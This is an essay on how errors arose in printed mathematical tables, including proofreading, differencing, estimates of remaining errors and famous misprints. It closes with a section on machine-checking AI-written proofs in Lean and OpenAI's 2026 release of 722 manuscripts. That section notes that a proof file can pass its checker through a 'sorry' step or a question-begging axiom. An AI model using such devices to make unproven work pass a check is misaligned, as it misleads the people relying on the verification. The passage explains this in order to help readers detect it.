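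Plates protect a table from new typesetting errors only as long as they remain usable. The publishers of Babbage's logarithms reset the whole table for the 1912 edition, presumably because the old plates were lost or unusable. Campbell-Kelly thinks Babbage would have disapproved, since resetting could introduce new errors and publishers could by then reproduce old pages in facsimile. Babbage had wished for such a method in the 1830s and named mathematical tables as a suitable use. Photographing an old or typed page avoids compositors' errors but reproduces any errors already on the page, so someone still has to check the page first.

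### Differencing the printed page

A proofreader checks printed figures against the copy. An operator can also check them without the copy, by keying them into a differencing machine and seeing whether they form a smooth sequence. The differences show wrong figures whether the computer, the copyist or the compositor introduced them, and the operator can identify his own keying mistakes by looking at the page. It is therefore better to difference the proofs than the manuscript, although differencing either can miss errors of one unit in the last place.

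Comrie used the National accounting machine to check many published tables. He collected several rewards from Brandenburg, a German table maker who had offered money for each error found in his seven-figure tables.

H.M. Nautical Almanac Office still depended heavily on proofreading for the almanac. In the 1930s most of the staff read 10 to 20 pages of proofs a week, and former members of the office helped. Comrie thought it wasteful to punch a figure on a card if the office would use it only once. According to George Wilkins, who edited Sadler's memoir, this attitude lasted for many years and made the staff reluctant to check the printing by punching cards from the proofs.

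### The American Air Almanac

After the 840 errors in his 1941 proofs, Eckert stopped using compositors. From 1942 to 1945 his office printed the pages of the Air Almanac on the IBM 405, directly from the punched cards that held the calculated figures. An ordinary 405 could print at most 88 characters a line, and its type was too coarse for a navigator to read in a shaking aircraft. Eckert's staff therefore used a modified machine with narrower type. It printed half the columns in one pass and the other half in a second pass, shifted by half a space, so that twelve characters fitted in an inch instead of six. A special printer that Eckert had designed in 1941 replaced it from the 1946 edition on.

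Machine-printed pages can still contain errors, because a type bar can stick or a card can be out of order. Eckert's staff punched a new set of cards from the final page proofs and compared them with the original cards on a reproducer, a machine that can both copy and compare cards. They also used the 405 to take differences of the data up to the sixth order.

Comparing the new cards with the originals on the reproducer shows where the page differs from the original cards, even in the last place. It cannot show an error on an original card, because the new card will have the same wrong figure. Differencing will usually reveal such an error, but it could miss a small one.

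The person punching the new cards sees only the printed page, so she does not know what figure to expect. Suppose that she misreads one figure in a thousand, and is equally likely to misread it as any of the nine other digits. To hide a printing error, she would have to misread the wrong figure as the right one, which happens once in 9,000 cases. Even if the pages had contained as many errors as the first proofs of 1941, the chance that any escaped would have been less than one in ten. However, her own mistakes would make about 2,200 of the year's 2.2 million figures disagree, and someone would have to look up each one.

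According to Columbia University Computing History, nobody ever reported an error in Eckert's almanacs. Some editions ran to nearly 200,000 copies, and American air and sea forces used them throughout the war, so many people could have found one. But a navigator who got a strange position might have blamed his sextant, and a wrong digit in the last place would rarely have mattered to him. The lack of reports is good evidence that serious errors were very rare, but weaker evidence that small ones were.

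### Estimating how many errors remain

An office that relied on proofreading had to decide when to stop. Comrie and Louis Milne-Thomson, a professor at the Royal Naval College, quarrelled over this when they prepared a book of four-figure tables together. Comrie was willing to spend a long time looking for the last few errors, but Milne-Thomson thought this unnecessary. Sadler later knew of one error in the published book and thought there were probably a few more, mostly in rounding.

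Sadler also recalls how Comrie counted the errors in a published factor table by Gifford. One independent reading found about 300 errors, a second found 20 more, and a third 5 more. Sadler asks what the chance was that more than one error remained. He gives the figures only as a rough illustration, but they allow an estimate.

If every reading catches the same share of the remaining errors, the fall from 300 errors found in the first reading to 20 in the second means that each reading catches 14 out of 15. The third should then have found one or two and left almost none. It found 5, which suggests that the errors left by then were harder to see. The fall from 20 to 5 means that a reading catches only three-quarters of the remaining errors, which would leave one or two after the third reading. If the last errors were harder still to see, more than that remained.

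Two readers who check separate copies of the same proof can estimate more directly how many errors remain. The mathematician George Polya explained how in *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976). Suppose reader A finds 30 errors and reader B finds 24, with 20 found by both. A found 20 of the 24 errors that B found, so A seems to catch five-sixths of all errors. Since A found 30, the total should be about 36. Together the readers found 30 + 24 − 20 = 34 different errors, so about 2 remain.

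In general, if the readers find a and b errors, with c in common, then

total ≈ ab/c.

Let N be the true total number of errors, and let p and q be the chances that A and B notice any given error. Then a is about pN, b is about qN and, if the readers work independently, c is about pqN, so ab/c is about N. Weisstein shows in *Proofreading Mistakes* that the number of errors both readers missed is about (a − c)(b − c)/c, which gives 10 × 4/20 = 2 in the example. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) supports Polya's argument with a rigorous theorem, which the argument had lacked.

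The estimate is older than Polya's note. Edward Deming and Chandra Sekhar published it in 1949, and demographers use it to estimate numbers of births, deaths and other vital events from incomplete records. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* quotes a 1976 editorial that reports this, along with a reader's objection that the formula has no value when c is zero. If two readers find no errors in common, they have probably missed many, but the formula cannot estimate how many.

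Small counts also make the result uncertain. In the example, the expected number of remaining errors is 2, but there might easily be 0 or 4.

The estimate assumes that the readers work independently. If B sees A's marks on the proof, he will find more of the errors A found, which raises c and lowers the estimated total. It also assumes that every error is equally easy to notice. This is rarely true of a page of figures, where a 7 in place of a 0 is easier to see than two swapped digits in the middle of a long number.

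Suppose a proof contains 100 errors, of which 80 are easy to notice and 20 are hard. Each reader has a 90 per cent chance of noticing each easy error but only a 20 per cent chance of noticing each hard one.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Each reader finds | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Both readers find | 64.8 | 0.8 | 65.6 |
| Neither reader finds | 0.8 | 12.8 | 13.6 |

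The formula gives a total of 76 × 76/65.6, or about 88 errors. The readers have found 86.4 between them, so they would expect fewer than two to remain, but nearly 14 do. The errors that both readers find are mostly easy ones, so the formula overestimates the share of errors each reader catches.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula for the joint failures of computer programs explains the size of the gap. If two similar readers both have the chance p of noticing a particular error, and p varies from one error to another, then c is about N times the average of p², and the estimate becomes

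ab/c ≈ N × (average of p)² / [(average of p)² + variance of p].

The estimate is therefore correct only if the variance is zero; otherwise it is too low. If the readers have different strengths, a covariance replaces the variance, as it does for programs written by different methods. If the covariance is negative, the estimate is too high. The estimate excludes errors that no reader could notice, such as a wrong figure in the copy they read from.

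*Confidence in Page Algorithm*, by Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer group that turns printed books into electronic texts, gives the same warning about Polya's formula. The group wanted a rule for when to stop proofreading a page, and the method it considered weighs the effort of another round against the harm from the misprints that round would probably catch.

Repeated readings make it harder to estimate how many misprints remain. A 1982 model of proofreading assumed that a reader has the same fixed chance of noticing every misprint. In *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, Tierney (1983) let the chance vary between misprints and compared the true expected number left with the model's prediction. After four readings, the prediction was too low by a factor of at least 2.5 in every case he tried, and by a factor of 22 in one he thought quite plausible.

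A factor this large can arise without misprints that are very hard to catch. Suppose the chance that a reading catches a misprint averages 0.95 and varies between misprints with a standard deviation of 0.05, following the beta distribution that Tierney used. Four readings then leave about 135 of every million misprints, while the fixed-chance model predicts about 6. A fifth reading would catch about 78 per cent of the 135, compared with the 95 per cent that the model assumes, and would leave about 30, where the model predicts fewer than one.

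### Experiments on reading and typing twice

The table offices left no controlled comparisons of their checking methods. Psychologists have since run such comparisons with people typing research data from paper forms, a task similar to setting a table in type or punching it on cards.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three data-entry methods. After training, each student typed 30 sheets containing six types of data. The single-entry group typed the sheets once. The visual-checking group typed them and then checked the entries against the paper by eye. The double-entry group typed everything twice to find and correct mismatches.

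Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry, and was not significantly better than no check at all. These errors gave two-thirds of the students who checked by eye a wrong value of coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently the items in a test agree. Alpha normally lies between 0 and 1, and some of their values were wrong by more than 0.40.

These results are evidence against Comrie's way of checking punched cards. Offices could buy a verifying punch, which signalled any difference when an operator keyed the figures a second time. Comrie disliked this in principle and had the cards printed as a list, which someone then proofread. But his staff were skilled. Sadler called the brothers A. J. and S. G. Daniels, who handled most of the almanac's copy and proofs, excellent proofreaders and completely dependable. The students had only brief training, so the factor of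 31 probably overstates how much accuracy Comrie lost by proofreading.

The clerk's skill may not change the ranking. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which examined four clinical trials of a drug against intestinal worms, cites earlier research in which double entry remained better whatever the clerk's skill, and whether one person typed the data twice or two people typed it once each. In duplicate computation, by contrast, Maskelyne had good reason to insist on separate people, because a computer who misunderstands an instruction will misunderstand it again, whereas a typist's slips are more or less random and seldom recur in the same place.

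Double entry does much less well in medical records than in the experiment. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, which pooled 84 published papers, gives an error rate of 0.29 per cent of fields for single entry and 0.14 per cent for double entry. At those rates, a table the size of Babbage's, with 108,000 entries, would have about 310 errors after single entry and 150 after double entry. The comparison is rough, because the rates come from different studies with different forms and staff, and individual databases ranged from 2 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields. But it suggests that typing twice sometimes removes only half of the errors, perhaps because some come from the paper forms rather than the typist.

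Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, also tested reading aloud, the method closest to that of the table offices. They typed 20 data sheets with deliberate errors and randomly assigned 412 undergraduates to find and correct the errors by double entry, by eye, by reading aloud with a partner, or by reading aloud alone.

Double entry was again substantially more accurate than the other methods, but slower. Students who read aloud alone were often substantially more accurate than those who worked with a partner, and for one type of data they also did better than those who checked silently. The experiment does not establish why working with a partner was less accurate, but a listener has to keep up with someone else's pace and can mishear, while a person reading alone sees both figures and can stop at any doubtful one. If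 the same holds for practised proofreaders, the offices that paid two people to read together could have had equal or better accuracy from one person reading aloud alone.

Barchard and colleagues also found that students correcting a mismatch in double entry could make the two versions agree with each other but not with the original sheet. The researchers suggested telling people to match the original, and perhaps giving the mismatches to someone who had typed neither version, a role like that of Maskelyne's comparer.

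## Errors that reached print

Few tables were proofread as many times as Babbage's logarithms, and most were printed with undetected errors. Estimates of how many depend on the counting method. An errata list contains only the errors that somebody noticed, so a long list may mean a carelessly made table or a closely examined one. Recomputing the entries, or comparing them with a more accurate table, gives a more reliable error rate.

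### Counts and how people made them

The best-known count of printed errors comes from Lardner's article on Babbage's engine. He took 40 volumes at random from a private collection of 140 and added up the errors listed in their errata, which came to more than 3,700, or about 93 per volume. He believed that a great many errors escaped for each one found, but his total cannot show that because it includes only acknowledged errors. He may also have counted one error several times if one volume had copied it from another.

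Lardner also collected reports on individual works. Recomputing one page of a multiplication table that Hutton made for the Board of Longitude, the government body that paid for navigational tables, revealed about 40 errors. One person found over 1,000 errors in the first edition of the Board's *Requisite Tables*, which navigators used alongside the almanac. Another of the Board's works, for correcting observed distances of the Moon, had seven folio pages of errata listing more than 1,100 errors, and the list itself contained mistakes. Francis Baily found over 500 errors in the solar and lunar tables from which the *Nautical Almanac* was for a long time computed. These errors are the most worrying, because computing the almanac twice from the same tables would not reveal them.

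Sang found 42 errors in 10,000 logarithms from Vlacq's table, a more reliable count because he had computed the logarithms himself. The French engineer Lefort used de Prony's manuscripts to draw up a full errata list for Vlacq's and Vega's logarithms of numbers. In December 1872 Glaisher read a paper to the Royal Astronomical Society on how logarithmic tables had become more accurate. He published results from it in *On Errors in Tables of Logarithms of Numbers* (1873) for actuaries, who had been following the correspondence about Sang's tables.

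The largest count of errors is for the trigonometric part of Vega's 1794 work, which he mostly reprinted from a table that Vlacq had published in 1633. Carl Friedrich Gauss estimated that between 31,983 and 47,746 of its last figures were wrong. According to Encyclopedia Britannica, Max von Leber later examined the entries for 1,060 angles and put the total at 43,326. That is nearly half of the 90,720 entries, which cover four functions for 22,680 angles. Von Leber estimated that 40,396 were wrong by one unit, 2,793 by two and 191 by three. These numbers add up to 43,380 rather than 43,326, so at least one of the encyclopedia's figures seems to be wrong.

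Many of the wrong figures probably came from Vlacq. Roegel compares 19 of Vlacq's logarithmic sines, for angles between 0°3′ and 0°57′, with modern values. Twelve are wrong, six of them by two units, and eleven of the twelve are too low. Chance errors would be too high about as often as too low, so Vlacq's computers may have cut off extra digits instead of rounding.

Other tables were much more accurate. Michael Taylor's table of 1792 gives the logarithms of sines and tangents for every second of arc, about 648,000 entries. A French calculator had prepared a similar table but gave up publishing it when he heard of Taylor's. Babbage later bought the manuscript, and a comparison of the two tables, directed by the physicist Thomas Young, found 19 errors in Taylor's.

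*Mathematical Tables—Errata* (1943), the errata column of the National Research Council's journal on tables, reports that F. W. Hoffman found 32 wrong entries in the eight-place sines that Leo Hudson and E. S. Mills published in 1941. The journal's editors found three more.

| Table | Errors found | Entries | Rate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vlacq, logarithms of 20,000 to 30,000 (1628) | 42 | 10,000 | 1 in 240 | Sang's recomputation |
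| Vega, trigonometric part (1794) | about 43,300 | 90,720 | 1 in 2 | Von Leber's sample of 1,060 angles |
| Taylor, sines and tangents (1792) | 19 | about 648,000 | 1 in 34,000 | Comparison with a separate manuscript |
| Factor tables up to nine million (1814–1883) | 141 | about 2.4 million | 1 in 17,000 | J. P. Gram's list of 1893, which D. N. Lehmer's table of 1909 confirmed |
| Hudson and Mills, sines (1941) | 35 | 5,400 | 1 in 150 | Comparison with several tables |

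The rates measure different things. Von Leber counted every wrong last figure. The smallest error on the list for Taylor is three units, so its compiler probably ignored smaller ones. Factor tables contain exact whole numbers, so they cannot have rounding mistakes.

### Last-place errors

Where error counts are large, most of the errors are of one or two units in the last place, including 40 of Vlacq's 42 and all 35 in Hudson and Mills. Many come from values that lie almost exactly halfway between two last-place units, which a human computer can round correctly only by carrying many extra figures.

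The sine of 48°15′, for example, is 0.74605737506… To eight places it rounds up to 0.74605738, because the dropped digits exceed half a unit in the eighth place by about 0.006 of a unit. Hudson and Mills and the US Coast and Geodetic Survey both printed 0.74605737. Hoffman first compared these two tables and looked further only where they disagreed, so he missed this error and two others they shared. Raymond Archibald and D. H. Lehmer of the journal found all three using older 15-place tables.

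The logarithm of 11,275 is an even closer case. Its decimals begin .05211 65505 49998, so a computer who carries 14 places gets .05211 65505 5000 and cannot tell which way to round. The tenth decimal should be 5. Glaisher pointed this out in 1872, but Johann Peters printed 6 in his ten-place table of 1922, although he had listed the cases that required 15 or 16 decimals. Comrie reported the error in the errata column, *Mathematical Tables—Errata* (1947), and noted that an early owner of one copy of Vlacq, perhaps Gardiner, had corrected the same entry by hand. Peters's figure is off by 0.50002 of a unit in the tenth decimal, compared with 0.49998 for the correct figure, a difference too small to have harmed any user.

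### Blunders in computing and printing

Lardner attributed 18 of the 19 errors in Taylor's table to the computer either forgetting to carry a 1 or carrying one that did not belong. All 18 errors are exactly 10, 100 or 1,000 units, which supports his explanation. If a compositor had picked up wrong pieces of type at random, only about two in nine of the wrong digits would have been off by one.

Some of these mistakes affected several entries. When Taylor's computer forgot a carry in the sine of 25°5′4″, that entry and the next five came out ten units too low. Lardner counted each such run as one mistake and found six forgotten carries and six false ones. He treated the tangent and cotangent of 23°48′19″ as separate cases, but their logarithms always add up to the same number, so the computer probably took one from the other. In that case, 11 carrying mistakes account for 18 of the errors.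 The remaining error is a 6 in place of a 9, which Lardner explained as a piece of type put back upside down. All 19 errors were large enough for differencing to reveal.

Obvious errors could survive in tables that specialists trusted. Comrie's proofreaders found two in Peters's ten-place logarithm table when they compared it with a new six-figure table. Peters's table gives .8434358934 for 69,731, where the fifth decimal should be 2, and .9749620114 for 93,748, where the third should be 1. It had been in print for about 25 years. Comrie wrote that the discovery surprised them greatly, and that their comparison could not have revealed errors beyond the sixth decimal.

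Readers found similar mistakes in the Mathematical Tables Project's volumes. Lowan reported in the 1945 errata, on the page where *Unpublished Mathematical Tables* begins, that the entry for 1.8190 in the table of hyperbolic sines starts with 2 instead of 3. The function passes 3 at about 1.8184, so the printer's copy probably kept the old whole number too long. A user could easily spot this error because the entry is a whole unit too low.

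The Project's error in the tangent of 1.5708 is harder to spot. The printed value is −27,224.18084, but it should be −272,241.80841. The tangent jumps from large positive to large negative values just before 1.5708, so the neighbouring entries at 1.5707 and 1.5709 are about 10,381 and −9,646. Either value looks plausible between them, and the differences there are far from smooth. J. A. Macdonald, a reader in Australia, reported the misplaced decimal point.

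### Errors from the source or the method

A table can also be wrong because its maker used a bad source or a faulty formula. The first cotangents and cosecants in the *Opus palatinum*, a large trigonometric table of 1596, were badly wrong. The last nine figures of the first cotangent were incorrect, and the error shrank until it disappeared on page 86. Errors of this kind occur when a computer divides by a sine with too few figures, since the missing figures matter most when the sine is small.

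Bartholomaeus Pitiscus recomputed the 86 pages, and in 1607 the publisher replaced them in the few copies still unsold. When J. C. Schulze published his collection of tables in Berlin in 1778, he used the Berlin Academy's copy, which still had the old pages. He therefore reprinted errors that Pitiscus had corrected.

Earle Buckingham's tables for gear designers (1935) show how a maker can hide an error. To convert degrees to radians, the computer took multiples of 0.01745329 instead of 0.01745329252. Each degree added an error of a quarter of a unit in the eighth decimal, so the entry for 18° was about 4½ units too low. Someone noticed this by comparing the entry with the exact value, π/10.

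Instead of starting again, the computer raised the last four entries up to 18° by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units and continued with the same shortened number, so the entry for 45° was more than 7 units too low. Spreading the change over four entries altered each first difference by only one unit, which looks like rounding, whereas raising one entry by 4 units would have produced a visible jump in the differences. The reviewer in the 1943 column wrote that it would be hard to match this "example of incompetent table-making".

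H. Brandenburg, the German table maker, made a mistake of method in computing the constant e. He printed it to 30 decimals but added the terms 1/n! only up to n = 20. The first omitted term, 1/21!, is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, so his value is wrong from the 20th decimal onwards. He printed Euler's correct value beneath his own and seemed to suggest that Euler was wrong.

### The logarithm of 52943

A misprint in a widely copied source could last for centuries. In 1871 Sang published a seven-place table of the logarithms of 20,000 to 200,000 and offered a free copy to anyone who found an error in it. A. W. Whitcom of Milwaukee wrote that the last figure for 52,943 was wrong. Sang had calculated only the logarithms of numbers above 100,000 himself, so the error came from an older table, and he traced it back to Vlacq.

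Sang also found the misprint's effect in John Newton's eight-place table of 1658, which came before the seven-place tables by Sherwin and the five later makers who repeated the misprint. Including Sang's own table, the misprint affected the work of eight table-makers in the 244 years between its printing and Whitcom's letter.

The error became harder to find as table-makers shortened the logarithm:

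| Decimals kept | Correct value | Value from Vlacq | Error in last-place units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .7238085468 | .7238085868 | 400 |
| 9 | .723808547 | .723808587 | 40 |
| 8 | .72380855 | .72380859 | 4 |
| 7 | .7238085 | .7238086 | 1 |
| 6 | .723809 | .723809 | 0 |

Differencing reveals the error in both Vlacq's table and Newton's, because an error of four units is large enough to show in the sixth differences. The first differences on either side of the error should be 821 and 820, but they are 825 and 816. Newton's users could not see this directly, because he printed the logarithms of the differences instead of the differences.

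In a seven-place table, the first differences around 52943 are 82, 82, 83, 81, 83 and 82. With the correct entry they would be 82, 82, 82, 82, 83 and 82. The wrong entry raises the largest sixth difference from 10 to 25. That exceeds Comrie's limit of 22, but about 800 sixth differences in a table of 100,000 correct entries would reach the limit by chance, so nobody had reason to single this one out.

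A more careful checker could have noticed that the true first difference here is 82.03. Correct rounding can turn it into 82 or 83, but never 81. He would then have known that either 52943 or 52944 was wrong, but not which one.

Babbage's readers compared every number up to 100,000 with Vega's ten-place table at least twice and still missed the error. Vega had therefore probably kept the misprint, although the readers may have overlooked a correct figure in his table. The error had little effect on calculations, so users had no reason to suspect it.

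### Six errors and a Chinese table

While preparing his logarithms, Babbage compared many tables and found the same six errors, which came from Vlacq, in most of them. According to Lardner, the errors were in 13 tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, and in six published in Paris, Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence. Only Vega's table and the later printings of Callet's were free of them.

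The Royal Society also owned a table printed in Chinese characters, which did not name a source. Babbage looked up the six numbers and found the same errors there. Roegel gives the entries:

| Number | Vlacq and the Chinese table | Correct logarithm | Error in the tenth decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24626 | 4.3913939751 | 4.3913938751 | +1,000 |
| 38962 | 4.5906413420 | 4.5906412420 | +1,000 |
| 57628 | 4.7606335875 | 4.7606335475 | +400 |
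| 57629 | 4.7606410436 | 4.7606410836 | −400 |
| 63747 | 4.8044597412 | 4.8044597512 | −100 |
| 67951 | 4.8321958424 | 4.8321958524 | −100 |

Each of the six errors is a single wrong digit. Two people working separately would almost never make the same six mistakes. Suppose a printer gets one entry in a thousand wrong, and each mistake changes one of ten decimals to one of nine other digits. The chance of a particular mistake in a particular entry is then 1 in 90,000. Even if the errors at 57628 and 57629 count as one accident, the chance of five such coincidences is less than 1 in 10²⁴.

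Shared errors identify a source only if other possible sources do not contain them. Vlacq copied a misprint in the logarithm of 80 from Briggs, and the Chinese table has it too, so someone who looked only at that entry might have concluded that the Chinese had copied Briggs. The layout also points to Vlacq, since his table and the Chinese one both have three columns of 50 logarithms on a page. Roegel adds that Babbage may already have known the Chinese table's source, because Vega's book mentions it, in which case the errors would have confirmed what he knew.

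All six errors change the seventh decimal by one unit when the logarithms are rounded to seven places, so a comparison of seven-place tables could reveal them. Rounding hides most errors in later decimals. An error of 100 units in the tenth decimal changes the rounded seventh figure in only about one case in ten. Babbage found two misprints of that size, which suggests that Vlacq's table contained perhaps 20, most of them harmless to anyone using seven places.

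Lardner blamed loose type for the errors at 57628 and 57629 in Vlacq's book. If he was right, the pressmen swapped the 4 and the 8 partway through the printing, and copies printed before that should have the right figures. He suggested comparing surviving copies to find out.

### Correcting a table after publication

Sang offered a free copy as a reward for reporting errors, and the offer worked within about a year. Vega had offered a reward before him, and Brandenburg did so later. Rewards encouraged people to report errors, but the maker then had to publish the correction accurately, and owners had to copy it into their books.

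Published corrections could themselves contain errors. The *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 printed a list of 19 errors in Taylor's logarithms. The sixth entry corrected the last four figures of a cosine from 3398 to 3298 but gave the wrong angle, so the almanac for 1833 told readers to change "cos. 4° 18′ 3″" to "cos. 14° 18′ 2″".

Lardner made fun of this series of corrections. He thought the second notice had introduced a new and worse error, and for the almanac of 1836 he proposed a third notice that would change the angle to 14°18′3″. He took the series as proof that people could not produce accurate tables without machines.

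A calculation shows that the 1833 notice was right and Lardner was wrong. The logarithmic cosine of 14°18′2″ is 9.9863298, whose last four digits match the 3298 in the correction. The logarithmic cosine of 14°18′3″ is 9.9863292. Lardner had apparently assumed that the seconds in the first notice were correct. If the almanac had printed his correction, readers would have looked for an error in an entry that was probably right.

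An error in Brandenburg's tables survived several corrections. His seven-figure table of 1923 has 62694 instead of 62684 in the cotangent of 2°46′32″. Comrie marked the error in his own copy and presumed that someone had told Brandenburg, but it is missing from Brandenburg's long 1927 list of corrections and was still in the 1931 edition. Brandenburg included it in an errata list of 1932 but repeated it in his six-figure table the same year. Comrie's proofreaders examined that table and missed the error. Alexander Katz of Jerusalem finally reported it, according to the 1947 column. The 1932 errata list also contained a misprint.

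From 1943 the errata column gave users a single place to report such errors. In its first year it published corrections to two books that many scientists used, R. A. Fisher and Frank Yates's *Statistical Tables* (1938) and George Snedecor's *Statistical Methods* (1940). Both contain a table for testing whether two variances differ by more than chance. The table gives the ratio of the variances that chance alone would exceed one time in a hundred.

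When the first variance has two degrees of freedom and the second has n, the ratio is

(n/2) × (100^(2/n) − 1).

The 1 percent point of F with 2 and n degrees of freedom is exactly 99 for n = 2, but Snedecor's table and Fisher and Yates's table both gave 99.01. For n = 3 it is 30.8165, which rounds to 30.82, but both gave 30.81. The shared errors suggest that one book copied the other or that both used the same source. Archibald found at least 53 more last-figure errors on one page of Snedecor, five of which were also in Fisher and Yates. He thought the four pages of the table might contain 200 such errors.

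The statisticians William Cochran and Gertrude Cox reported other mistakes in Fisher and Yates. In one, the printer had lost the first digit of 4,496,388, leaving 496,388. A statistician would probably notice a number nine times too small but miss a ratio that was wrong by 0.01.

### Whether the errors did harm

Some modern accounts of Babbage's engine say that faulty tables contributed to shipwrecks. Lardner named no wreck in his list of table errors, although one would have strengthened his argument for public support of the machine. Wrecks may still have occurred, since a navigator who died because of a wrong entry could not have reported it, but the absence of a documented case gives no support to the claim that there were many.

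Lardner also had a reason to exaggerate. According to Doron Swade in *Automatic Computation*, he earned his living as a popular lecturer and based the article on talks he had given in northern English cities in 1834. His hosts had thought Babbage's mathematics too hard for their audiences, so he talked about the scandal of faulty tables instead. The Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner* gives the same account and adds that experts disagreed about whether errors in tables were a serious problem. Swade names three who rejected the engines as a practical way to make tables: George Airy in England, Nils Selander in Sweden and Leverrier in France.

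Swade also criticises Lardner for ignoring how tables improved over decades as users reported errors. This is a fair objection to the total of 3,700, because users can correct the errors listed in errata. But this process removed errors unevenly. Vega corrected the six errors that Babbage later found, while the misprint at 52943 lasted until 1872. New tables also introduced new errors, as Peters's logarithms did in 1922. An expert could also have rejected the engine without thinking the tables were safe, because he preferred to spend the money on human computers.

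Babbage's son Henry completed a calculating machine that printed multiples of π in 1910. Readers reported errors in the printed sheet, according to Fourmilab's *The Analytical Engine*, and the machine had also used only the first 29 digits of π. The errors did not support Lardner's claim that only a machine could make errors impossible.

The likely harm depends on the kind of error. An error of one unit in the seventh decimal of a logarithm changes the result by about 2.3 parts in ten million, or roughly two metres in a voyage of 5,000 nautical miles. The largest errors on the list for Taylor, at 1,000 units, change a result by 0.023 per cent, or about a quarter of a mile in 1,000 miles. Errors in an almanac were more dangerous, since an error of one minute of arc in a lunar distance could put a ship's position off by up to 27 nautical miles.

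The best direct estimate of how many errors reached print comes from a navigation table that sailors and airmen used in the Second World War. At the Ladd Observatory in Rhode Island, Charles Smiley used punched-card machines to recompute two of the quantities in J. Y. Dreisonstok's tables. He found 2,892 errors in the 1942 edition, including 203 of two or more units in the last place. The largest could put a position off by about 4.4 nautical miles, but Smiley described this as a theoretical maximum that would probably not occur in ordinary navigation.

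A navigator's choice of method could matter more than misprints. Samuel Herrick examined another widely used set of American tables, by Arthur Ageton, whose instructions warned navigators against certain sights. Herrick showed that the usual way of using the tables could give an altitude wrong by six minutes of arc, even for sights that the warning allowed. According to *Unpublished Mathematical Tables*, he also found that an error of one minute could occur for sights far from those the instructions warned against. Proofreading would not have removed the six-minute error, which corresponds to about six nautical miles and is larger than the worst error that Smiley found in Dreisonstok.

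## Machine checks on AI-produced research results

Smiley could find thousands of errors in Dreisonstok's navigation tables because each entry had one right value and a formula for computing it. Few research results can be checked this way. Mathematical theorems come closest, since a proof is either valid or invalid, and a computer program can check a proof if somebody writes it out in enough detail. In 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs in large numbers. On 6 October OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model.

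### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant such as Lean reads definitions, a theorem and its proof, all written in a formal language. It checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. This is stricter than any check in the table offices, because Lean has no tolerance for small errors. Anyone can repeat the check on their own machine.

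A writer can cheat inside the file by using the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, or by adding an axiom that assumes what the proof is meant to establish. Both are easy to find by searching the file.

It is much harder to tell whether the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof is valid, because the two may differ. In an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), the theorem is that the cubic p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The deliberately wrong proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1.

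When asked to write this argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original proof is still wrong. Similarly, a copyist who corrected a figure while making the fair copy would have left the error on the original sheet.

### The October release

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The 722 manuscripts form 372 families. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing power as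 three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and about 216 do not. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, so it may have verified a few of those without a Lean proof by other means.

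Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and admits that some of the unformalised results may be faulty. Two months earlier, in August, the company had published ten results, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of those results in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

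The first errors came to light within a day of release, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on that manuscript's construction. A wrong logarithm of a prime spreads through a table in the same way, but differencing exposes it there. A reader of the two dependent manuscripts would have seen nothing odd without tracing the argument back to its source.

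Reports differ on who found the sign error. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts, while Fakti reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems through an internal audit. If OpenAI did find the error that way, it could presumably have run the audit before publishing.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs or clarify conditions. With the three withdrawals, that makes 17 of 722, or 2.4 per cent. Like the errata lists that Lardner added up, this figure includes only the errors that somebody noticed, in this case almost immediately. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected more. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the manuscripts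 without a Lean proof.

There seems to be no published count of the manuscripts that outside mathematicians have confirmed or rejected. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted said the release includes solutions to hundreds of open questions, but has not endorsed them. Much of the reaction concerns readability. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder, finding the papers he looked at better at citing other people's work. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

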